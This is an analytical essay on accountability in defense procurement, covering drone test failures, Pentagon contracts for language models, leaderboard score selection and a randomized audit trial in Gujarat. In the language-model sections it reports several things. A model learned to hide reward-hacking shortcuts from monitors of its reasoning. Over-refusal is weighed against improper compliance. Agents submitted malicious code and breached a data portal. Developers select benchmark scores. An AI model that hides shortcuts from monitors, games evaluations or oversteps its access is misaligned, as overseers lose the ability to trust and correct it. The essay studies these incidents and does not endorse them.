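Anduril answered the reports about its products in a blog post, which the newsletter Defense Tech Signals says was titled *How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built*. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote. It presented test failures as part of its method and said the reported failures were a tiny fraction of its tests.

There is a lot of truth in this. A company that never fails in developmental testing is probably running easy tests. The Daily Wire's *Crashed drones from defense startup highlight American ingenuity not failure* argues that the United States has long developed advanced weapons this way. According to Albergotti's *Anduril CEO* (2025), Anduril also promised to develop technology first and sell it to the government afterward, a model in which the company pays for many of its early failures itself.

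But a low overall failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the tests were. Suppose a drone makes 200 flights, ten of them after being dropped from another aircraft, and its only two crashes happen on those ten flights. The overall failure rate is 1 percent, but a buyer who wants to drop the drone from aircraft should expect a rate closer to the 20 percent seen on those flights.

This general defense of testing also doesn't address what Anduril told its customers before the failures. Reuters interviewed more than a dozen people, including former Anduril employees and military officials, and described a gap between the company's claims of battlefield readiness and how some of its drones performed. A company can fail often and still be honest about it, but the sailors' complaint about misguidance was about a product being called ready while it was still failing.

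Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, blamed the criticism partly on established contractors. He told Albergotti that they were right to go after Anduril and would "fight dirty." Established contractors have a motive to spread bad news about Anduril, but the sailors who towed in the boats had no obvious motive to do so.

### GAO on how the Navy develops autonomous systems

GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems*, published on June 15, 2026, is the public version of a classified report from March 2025. GAO staff interviewed more than 200 officials and visited the Navy centers and squadrons most involved in testing these systems. Their work ended two months before the boats stopped in the May exercise, so the report doesn't evaluate any of the accidents.

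GAO found that the Navy had researched autonomous systems for decades but had limited success in turning them into programs that buy equipment for the fleet. Priorities shifted as leaders changed. Autonomous systems also had to compete for money with ships, submarines and aircraft carriers, which encouraged Navy officials to organize their work around a particular vessel and fix its requirements at the start. The Navy did this with its largest autonomous surface vessel and its largest undersea one, and both efforts had problems. In its June 2025 annual weapons assessment, GAO reported that delays might keep the undersea vessel, the Orca, from becoming a formal program, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Says Navy To Merge MUSV and LUSV Programs*.

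The Navy's experiments were more encouraging. GAO said they were helping officials work out how to use autonomous systems and what to require of them. It also said that unclear responsibilities caused confusion and inefficiency. GAO recommended managing the systems as a single portfolio and developing them in repeated cycles, as leading companies do, with requirements that change based on what the product has demonstrated.

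This is sensible engineering advice, but it makes honest scoring harder. If the Navy asks for a boat that avoids collisions in heavy seas, then changes the requirement to moderate seas after a bad trial, the boat may meet the new requirement without having improved. The change could be reasonable. To interpret a later report that the boat met its success metrics, readers would need the original requirement, the new one and the date of the change. The Pentagon's guide on prototype agreements tells officials to share such updates with the companies, but the public has no comparable way to follow them.

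GAO examined how the Navy organizes and pays for development, and its public findings don't cover whether contractors report test results accurately. The Navy agreed with GAO's recommendations and has since reorganized. *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Navy put 47 programs under one office in December 2025. *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (U.S. Navy, 2026) announced another change in August, intended to bring development, requirements and buying closer together. That should reduce the confusion GAO described, but it could also leave fewer people outside the office with a reason to question whether a boat met its requirements.

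### The Air Force's drone wingmen

The Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside piloted fighters. In April 2024 it chose Anduril and General Atomics to develop the first ones. In June 2026 it gave both companies production contracts, with a goal of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade.

The two companies had different ideas about what a first flight should demonstrate. General Atomics had a person fly its jet remotely in August 2025, as it does with all its new aircraft, because this produces better data and lowers the risk. Anduril planned to have software take off, fly and land its jet from the start. *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025) quotes an Anduril vice president as saying, "There is no stick and throttle." Anduril's flight would reveal little about how the software handled a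 surprise, even though the approach sounds more advanced, because the jet would follow a preplanned route under supervision from the ground.

Anduril told reporters in September 2025 that it was "within spitting distance" of that flight and expected to keep to the schedule. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that the engine of Anduril's jet had been damaged in August, ahead of a planned Air Force test flight. The Daily Wire mentions a nail found after a ground run. A nail in an engine has no bearing on the autonomy software, and Anduril had several aircraft in ground tests, so its confidence in September may have been justified.

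Anduril's jet fired a missile in July 2026 and General Atomics's did so in November, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Each aimed at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, so neither test involved hitting a real aircraft. The tests showed that the jets could release a missile in flight. In its published statements, the Air Force doesn't explain how much of each engagement the software handled or what a person had to approve.

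The Air Force awarded the production contracts before both firings, so the contracts didn't depend on the results. The Army also ordered the Sergeant York before testing it realistically, though the Air Force had at least flown its prototypes before ordering. Later orders could depend on the missile tests and on Emerald Flag, an exercise planned for December 2026. A spokesperson said the Air Force would not discuss its test plans or desired outcomes beforehand but would "provide limited details" afterward.

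### Does buying the software separately help?

Six other companies are competing to develop the wingmen's autonomy software, according to *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026). Buying the software separately from the aircraft could make it easier to work out why a flight failed, if the Air Force can run different software on the same aircraft.

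Suppose it flies two aircraft with two software packages, 20 times in each combination, and counts the failed missions:

| | Software X | Software Y |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 2 failures | 9 failures |
| Aircraft B | 3 failures | 10 failures |

Software Y fails often on both aircraft, so the fault is probably in Y. If Y failed often only on aircraft B, the fault would probably be in how Y and B work together. The buyer can't make this comparison when one company supplies both the software and the aircraft and the buyer tests only that combination.

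Clearer attribution also makes payment by results fairer. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, incentives should be weaker when performance is measured with more noise. If a software company loses money whenever an engine fails, its pay reflects a lot of noise it can't control. Scoring the software and the engine separately would remove some of that noise.

The comparison takes many flights, however, because six software packages on two aircraft make 12 combinations. Demonstrating 90 percent reliability at 80 percent confidence would take 16 flights without a failure for each combination, or 192 in total, and a major software update could require repeating them. The Air Force would presumably drop some packages early.

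The bigger problem is the connection between the parts. If a jet turns too late, the autonomy software may have sent the command late, or the aircraft's flight controls may have been slow to respond. Each company will suspect the other's product. The boat accidents of 2025 reportedly involved this kind of breakdown between onboard systems and outside software, and a year later there is still no official public explanation of who was responsible.

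Buying the software separately therefore seems to help only if the government also controls the evidence. It would need synchronized recordings from both sides of the connection and a rule, agreed before the flights, for scoring failures that neither company caused alone. HII's arrangement is simpler in one respect, because HII both supplied the software and led the project. DIU could hold one company responsible for the result, even if it couldn't easily tell which part had failed.

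### What the buyer knew and what the public knew

Most of the failures described here became public through journalists, but in most cases the companies could not have hidden them from the military. In November 2025, an aircraft dropped an Anduril Altius drone over a Florida base, and the drone plunged 8,000 feet into the ground. A second one crashed in a separate test. Reuters learned of both crashes from a test summary written by the Air Force, the customer, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

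The military can also stay silent about a malfunction. In September 2026, Iran announced that it had captured an Anduril underwater drone near the Strait of Hormuz. A US spokesperson said only afterward that the drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier, according to *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’* (Vincent, 2026). American forces had been operating the drone and had an obvious reason not to announce that it was drifting near Iran.

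| Failure | What the military knew | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Navy boats idle, May 2025 | Its staff towed them in and wrote a report | Press report, November 2025 |
| Support boat capsizes, mid-2025 | It happened during a Navy test | Press reports that summer |
| Two boats collide, July 2025 | Officials were trying to fix the stalled boat | Press report, August 2025 |
| Wingman engine damaged, August 2025 | No public record of when the Air Force was told | Press report, November 2025 |
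| Two Altius drones crash, November 2025 | An Air Force test summary recorded both | Press report the same month |
| Underwater drone fails, September 2026 | US forces were operating it | US statement after Iran's announcement |

Public silence is therefore poor evidence that a company misled its buyer. A company's report to a program office that conflicted with recordings of the same test would be better evidence, but no such pair is public for any of these systems. It is unclear whether any payment depended on the May exercise, so the sailors' complaint can't be tied to a contract that paid for results.

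GAO can legally look for that kind of conflict because prototype agreements worth more than $5 million must normally let it examine the company's records for up to three years after the final payment. But the requirement doesn't cover a company that has signed no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year, which could exempt a startup on its first military project.

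## Language models sold to the military

The Pentagon has also used prototype agreements to buy large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike a stalled drone boat, which sailors have to tow in, a language model's wrong answer can go unnoticed unless someone checks it, because it often reads just like a right one. The buyer needs to know how often the model is wrong, and much of the public information about that comes from developers.

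### Ceilings of $200 million and commitments of $2 million

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The Pentagon had listed OpenAI's agreement a month earlier. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows," in which a model works through a task with several steps instead of answering a single question.

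The ceilings were about 100 times what the government initially committed. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists "fixed amount" prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase, which must be xAI by elimination. The government committed $1,999,998 to each at signing. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record on OpenAI's agreement, still shows a total of $2.0 million at the end of March 2026. By then an amendment had extended the work by a year, to June 2027, and raised the recorded value by one dollar. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* gives the same total for Anthropic as of August 2025. The companies may have received more since those dates, or under classified agreements.

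What triggers payment is not public. Under a fixed-amount agreement, the Pentagon could pay when a model passes a test, but it could equally pay when the company delivers software or submits a monthly report. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* describes the deals as contracts under which the Pentagon pays for services as it orders them. That conflicts with the official notice, and such contracts would instead give the companies an incentive to encourage more use.

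A later production order was probably worth more to the companies than the first $2 million. An OpenAI spokesperson said the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement," according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*. It is unknown whether a company must reach a minimum test score to complete one of these prototypes successfully.

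The deals that followed are no clearer:

| Date | Agreement | What is public about payment |
|---|---|---|
| June and July 2025 | Prototypes from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Ceilings of $200 million, with about $2 million each committed at signing |
| October 2025 | OpenAI and US Cyber Command, for "AI platform training" | $3.5 million committed |
| May 2026 | Eight companies, for use on classified networks | Almost nothing |
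| September 2026 | OpenAI and all levels of US government | No license fee, and usage at half price |

The Cyber Command deal, recorded in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*, committed more money than the public record shows was committed under OpenAI's $200 million agreement. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists the companies in the May deals as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released virtually no contract details.

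Five of those eight companies were not among the four chosen in 2025, so completing one of those prototypes can't have been a condition for joining the classified networks. Anthropic was among the four but got no deal in May, because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over permitted uses. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the plan to move the company's classified work to other suppliers. Neither the choice of the eight companies nor the exclusion of Anthropic seems to have depended on a test score.

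OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes the September deal, which is government-wide. It is unclear how much military use the deal covers. Under its terms, OpenAI earns more when officials use its models more, whether or not the answers are right. A reputation for inaccuracy might eventually reduce usage, but only if users notice the errors.

### What the companies must deliver

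The most detailed evidence about the agreements comes from more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information between the company and the Pentagon. The companies' tasks include briefings on how their models perform and forecasts of risk. Anthropic described its own work similarly, saying it included prototypes tuned on Pentagon data and exchanges of "performance data."

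OpenAI's deliverables also include testing its own model, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). The public can't tell whether government staff repeat the tests. An amendment dated February 27, 2026 lets OpenAI place its engineers with military commands to help staff use the system. Those engineers could help the military spot failures early, but the military might come to depend on them to explain what went wrong with their own employer's product. The Pentagon blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The papers released on Google's and xAI's agreements contain no such section.

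One released document contains a request for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates," meaning one that would rarely decline a military request. OpenAI said the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed agreement left it out. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard that. None of the released documents is marked as a draft. A separate document shows that both sides agreed to some version of the amendment on February 6, but it remains unclear which version they signed.

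The Pentagon had a legitimate reason to ask. Commercial models sometimes refuse harmless questions about weapons, which makes them useless to an ordnance officer. But the refusal rate would be a poor thing to pay for. Suppose staff send two models the same 1,000 requests, of which 950 are proper and 50 are ones that a careful officer would turn down:

| | Proper requests refused (of 950) | Improper requests refused (of 50) | Overall refusal rate |
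|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38 | 45 | 8.3% |
| Model B | 10 | 5 | 1.5% |

Model B has a much lower refusal rate, but it carries out 45 requests it should have declined, compared with five for model A. A contract would need to measure refusals of proper and improper requests separately. Somebody would also have to decide beforehand which requests are improper, and the Pentagon and a developer might disagree.

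### System cards and the buyer's own tasks

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing the tests they ran, the scores and the known risks. Some cards include unflattering results. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 showed that the model did worse than its predecessor at withholding forbidden content when a request included an image, according to Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards*.

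A system card may describe a different model from the one the military uses. Anthropic built separate Claude Gov models for national security agencies. Reason magazine cites a report that these have "looser guardrails" and notes that Anthropic has not published the modified principles that govern them. By September 2026 the Pentagon was also deploying versions of other companies' models tuned for military use. Tuning can change how often a model refuses, guesses or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a document, so a card for the public version is weak evidence of how the military version behaves.

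The tests may not measure what the buyer wants to know either. When DefenseScoop asked in 2025 how the companies had tested their models for the Pentagon, an Anthropic official replied that Claude models were the least likely on the market to "hallucinate," or make things up, and cited the MASK leaderboard. But Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. A model that has learned the wrong range for a missile can still score well if it gives the same range under pressure, so the MASK results don't support the official's claim about hallucination, though the claim may be true.

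A military buyer needs error rates on its own tasks because a general accuracy score can be badly misleading. Suppose analysts use a model to search 10,000 intelligence reports for the 100 that mention missile movements. The model finds 95 of them and wrongly flags 198 of the other 9,900, or 2 percent. It classifies about 98 percent of the reports correctly, yet about two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. Analysts could tolerate that if they read every flagged report, but it would be dangerous if another program acted on the flags automatically.

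The Pentagon's published figures don't include error rates. DW reports that more than 1.3 million defense personnel used the department's AI portal, GenAI.mil, in its first five months, and that the department credited it with cutting "many tasks from months to days." Readers can't tell from these figures how much of the time saved people spent correcting mistakes, or how many mistakes remained.

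The companies also differ in how much they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers out of 100 on how openly they document their models. The average was about 40, and xAI got 14. The index measures disclosure, not performance, so xAI's low score means that buyers have less information to check about its model, Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal in August 2026.

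### Twenty-seven private versions

The best-documented case of selective reporting by AI developers involves a public ranking, Chatbot Arena, rather than a military contract. Visitors to the site ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, which developers use in their advertising.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues analyzed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

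The resulting advantage comes partly from luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, and the copies received ratings 17 points apart, with four other models between them. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating is typically off by 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Reporting only the best of several drone trials overstates performance in the same way.

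Meta also entered a version that the public couldn't get. It ranked second on the site, but TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that the version Meta released ranked 32nd.

Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 models with freely available weights had together received less than a third. To measure how much this data helps, they trained versions of a model with different amounts of it. On a related test of chat answers, the version trained with no Arena data won 23.5 percent of its comparisons, and the version trained mostly on Arena data won 49.9 percent. The second version did no better on a general knowledge test, which suggests that training on Arena data mostly tunes a model to the ranking.

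The site's operators replied that any developer could test privately and that running more tests than a rival wasn't unfair. They were partly right, since some of the 27 versions were presumably better than others, and picking the best one is ordinary engineering. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies the study criticized. But neither fact explains why identical copies got different ratings. A buyer can correct for that luck only by learning how many versions the developer tried.

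There is no evidence that any company gave the Pentagon scores selected in this way. But the study shows that large AI developers select scores when a ranking brings them publicity, which is usually worth less than a production order.

### Testing by the government

The Pentagon's AI office has given few details about its own tests. In 2025 it told DefenseScoop that it would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during prototyping, and declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the office's predecessor, said confidence in a model should come from both the companies' internal tests and the government's. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because the government could then examine the models much more closely. Anthropic said it does not share its weights. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer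 at the AI Now Institute, argued that proper testing takes much longer than the schedule for these awards allowed.

The office has shown that it can test models on military tasks. In a pilot that the Pentagon described in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three popular language models on summarizing medical notes and giving medical advice. They reported over 800 potential weaknesses and biases. These findings are much closer to what a buyer needs than a leaderboard ranking, although they don't show how often the models make mistakes.

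Measuring an error rate would be fairly cheap. By the formula for tests with no failures, 299 correct answers in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that a model errs on less than 1 percent of similar requests. If an expert takes ten minutes to check each answer, that is about 50 hours of work per task. The hard part is repeating it for many tasks, and again whenever the developer updates the model. (The Pentagon also has its own rules for operational testing of AI.)

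Government tests can also find problems without stopping a purchase. Senator Warren's *Letter to Hegseth re Grok in classified systems* (March 2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that a classified National Security Agency (NSA) review had found security concerns with Grok that other models didn't have. The Pentagon had reportedly already agreed to allow Grok in classified systems, and Warren asked whether it had done any testing and evaluation of its own. The same month, Senator Warner's office (2026) criticized the department's January AI strategy for disregarding testing. The public learned of the NSA review only through the press. The review remains classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the concerns were minor or whether the Pentagon required fixes.

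The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, publishes more. Because it has no program to keep on schedule, it has less reason than a program office to want a model to pass. In September 2025 it released an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested alongside it. CAISI also tests American models under voluntary agreements. The same month, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it had fixed them within a business day.

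These tests cover security, which matters to every user. CAISI's published results don't show how often a model misreads a logistics report or invents a source in an intelligence summary, so the Pentagon would have to measure those error rates itself.

In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the framework works like a licensing system in practice. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

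Early access could let officials check a developer's claims before anyone buys the model. It could also create a new test that developers have to pass. If a bad result can delay a launch, a developer has a strong financial reason to influence which version officials see and how they interpret its failures, even if its Pentagon contract doesn't pay for test scores. Outsiders can't judge whether this happens. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

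### A penalty that hid shortcuts

An accident at Google illustrates how pressure can reduce disclosure without fixing the underlying behavior. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how the model reached its answer. During training, a model may find shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was behaving much better. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in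 its reasoning.

Google's result is only analogous to a contractor losing money whenever its report mentions a failure, and it isn't evidence about how defense contractors behave. Training adjusted the model's internal numbers until penalized text became less common, which doesn't require any intent to deceive. A company has managers who decide what to report, engineers who may object, and lawyers who know the penalties for fraud. Its payments also may not depend on what its report mentions. The result does suggest asking, for any contract, whether the buyer penalizes failures or reports of them.

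### Why a developer might report its failures anyway

Google published that mistake itself, and other developers have disclosed more serious ones. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, Fortune, October 2026). That month, Anthropic published its own assessment of a British government test in which one of its models had submitted malicious code to a real software project. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

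Reputation may explain some of this. Customers who expect failures to leak will trust a company more if it reports them first. Competitors that stay silent may then look worse, as Grossman's and Milgrom's models predict. Researchers at these companies also want to publish, and many care about safety for its own sake.

Voluntary disclosure can come late. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Three months could be a long time for a military using a similar agent to go without a warning. Outsiders also can't count the incidents a company chose not to publish.

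Liability gives developers reasons both to disclose weaknesses and to hide them. Business Law Today describes how both sides in lawsuits, including a wrongful-death case against OpenAI, now use system cards to establish what a developer knew and when. Concealing a known danger risks a larger judgment if the evidence comes out, but documenting every weakness gives future plaintiffs a list of them. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend accurate but vague wording, which is a form of selective reporting. The False Claims Act adds pressure to report accurately mainly when a false statement could affect payment, and nobody outside the Pentagon and the companies knows whether test results affect payment for these models.

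The Pentagon also shows little sign of rewarding candor. In July 2025, the month xAI won its agreement, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, yet it later gained access to classified systems. Anthropic had published a good deal about its models' failures, but it lost its military business in a dispute over permitted uses. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they give developers no obvious commercial reason to tell the Pentagon more.

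The developer may not know about failures on classified networks. Biddle reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in a US airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren in Iran. The drone company in the earlier example knew far more about its product than the Army did. With a language model, the developer knows how it trained and tested the model, but the military knows which tasks it assigned and can find out which answers were wrong. Even a candid developer could not report the error rate on those tasks unless the military recorded the errors and shared them.

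## A randomized trial of who pays the auditor

A buyer that distrusts a developer's own figures can bring in an outside tester, but someone has to choose and pay that tester. The strongest causal evidence that it matters who does this comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

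### Auditors who wanted to be hired again

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid an approved audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

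The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the economists that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. The easiest way to charge so little was to skip some of the measurements. A plant that disliked its auditor's findings could also hire someone else, so a reputation for leniency brought in business.

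### The new system

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The economists randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, and the other 240 kept the usual one. The new system had four parts:

- The economists chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool of research money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
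- Staff from independent engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 percent of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The economists could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

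### Honest reports and somewhat cleaner plants

The new system eliminated about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. The intervals below follow from the standard errors that Duflo and colleagues published:

| Outcome | Usual system | Change under the new system | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings reported within the legal limit over the share that rechecks found | 28.8 points | −23.4 points | −31.0 to −15.8 |
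| Excess of readings reported just below the limit (75 to 100% of it) | 27.0 points | −18.5 points | −25.2 to −11.8 |
| Actual pollution, in standard deviations (a measure of spread) | 0.08 above the recheck average | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Readings actually within the limit | 57.3% | +2.7 points | −2.6 to +8.0 |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

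The effect on pollution is less certain. It came mostly from wastewater, and a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system account for part of it. When the economists capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, and the confidence interval barely excluded zero. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a history of violations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28 percent without a range.

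The new system did not detectably increase the share of readings within the limit, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even when its auditor reported accurately.

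About 30 percent of the plants in each group filed no audit report in a typical year, so better auditors had no report from them to correct. The economists suspected that especially dirty plants were less likely to file.

### Bunching just below the limit

The clearest sign of misreporting was in the readings for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. Auditors under the usual system reported readings between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit at 73 percent of plants, and above the limit at 7 percent. Rechecks found readings in that range at 19 percent of plants and above the limit at 59 percent.

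The auditors' readings bunched just under the limit but the rechecks didn't, which points to misreporting. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or officials had set the limit where most plants already were, the rechecks would have bunched too. The rechecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. That could happen if auditors skipped the measurement and wrote down a number just under the limit without knowing how clean the plant was.

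A military buyer could run the same check on test scores. In the drone trial with 20 attempts, a drone passes with at most three scored failures. If the Army had records of 100 such trials, and every drone really succeeded 80 percent of the time, about 21 trials should end with three failures and 22 with four. If developers got one failure struck whenever that turned a fail into a pass, about 42 trials would have three failures and none would have four. Real drones differ in quality, but those differences would spread the scores out, not leave a gap at four failures.

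Some bunching would be innocent. Long-range drones in the Drone Dominance qualifier had to fly at least 10 kilometers, so a pilot who had flown that far might have seen no reason to continue. The buyer therefore needs something like Gujarat's rechecks. It could keep the scores recorded before any no-test rulings, or have government staff repeat a random sample of trials.

The check also needs many results. If only four trials end within one failure of the pass mark, all four will land on the passing side by luck about one time in 16. Few weapons go through enough trials, but a foundry that tests hundreds of batches of submarine steel has enough results. The check would also miss a developer who invents results well above the pass mark instead of just above it.

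### Which part of the reform worked?

The trial can't be used to separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every plant under that system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Without rechecks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee without doing a more honest audit.

The evidence on the bonuses is weaker. When the bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.08 to 0.44. Actual pollution seemed to be falling at the time, so the jump probably reflects more honest reporting. This assumes that nothing else changed for those plants at the turn of the year.

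Laboratory experiments can more cleanly separate the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying the auditor. In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés had volunteers play firms and auditors for money. The auditors saw imperfect evidence about whether a firm was good or bad and then reported on it. They gave a favorable report 74 percent of the time when the firm chose and paid them, 60 percent when it only paid them, and 64 percent when it did neither. Letting the firm choose its auditor seems to have made auditors more lenient, while payment alone did not.

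In the second study in Pensamiento and Valdés's online appendix, the corresponding figures were 69, 64 and 62 percent. Those differences could easily be due to chance, although auditors chosen by the firm were still clearly more lenient when the evidence pointed strongly to a bad firm. In the first study, firms with first choice took the most lenient auditors 65 percent of the time, and the others did so at most 42 percent of the time. If these results carry over to defense, a contractor could pay for a test without much harm as long as someone else picked the tester. But the players were about 20 years old on average, and the experimenters reshuffled them every round, so no auditor depended on one client for years.

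Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire (2019), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, ran experimental markets in which either a company's manager or an independent party hired the auditor. Audit quality rose when the independent party hired auditors at random and told them they were working for investors. It rose further when accurate auditors were more likely to get work. This supports Gujarat's accuracy bonuses, though the reward in the experiment was future work instead of cash.

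Field evidence from carbon offsets is weaker. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) summarizes a study of 95 projects that earlier research had found to overstate their climate benefits. Of the auditors still active with Verra, the largest offset registry, 64 percent had approved at least one of these projects. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that the researchers deliberately picked bad projects out of 2,485. The objection is fair if the study is used to estimate how often audits fail, but the study still suggests that the failures weren't confined to a few auditors.

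### What happened after the trial

Some plants hired honest auditors even under the usual system. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared 17 audit firms that plants had hired themselves in *What Does Reputation Buy*. Fifteen seemed to underreport pollution, seven of them by a statistically clear margin. More accurate firms seemed to earn more, although the sample was too small to be sure, and their clients faced fewer costly penalties. The economists suggest that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to prove they were clean. Grossman and Milgrom predicted this kind of voluntary disclosure, but it did little to expose the dirtier plants.

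A related experiment limits the case for random checks. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of government inspections at some Gujarat plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. In their simulations, inspections at plants the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. Random rechecks are useful for measuring whether testers are honest, but an inspector looking for faults should check where faults are likely, which for a drone might mean in fog and under jamming.

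Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. Software picks the auditor, so officials have no say, but plants still pay the fee. J-PAL gives no results for the statewide version, so it is unclear how much of the trial's effect survived. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also allocate auditors at random, according to TaxTMI, a tax and law site. Policy Circle argues in *Environment Audit Rules 2025* that the national system also needs pooled fees and repeat audits.

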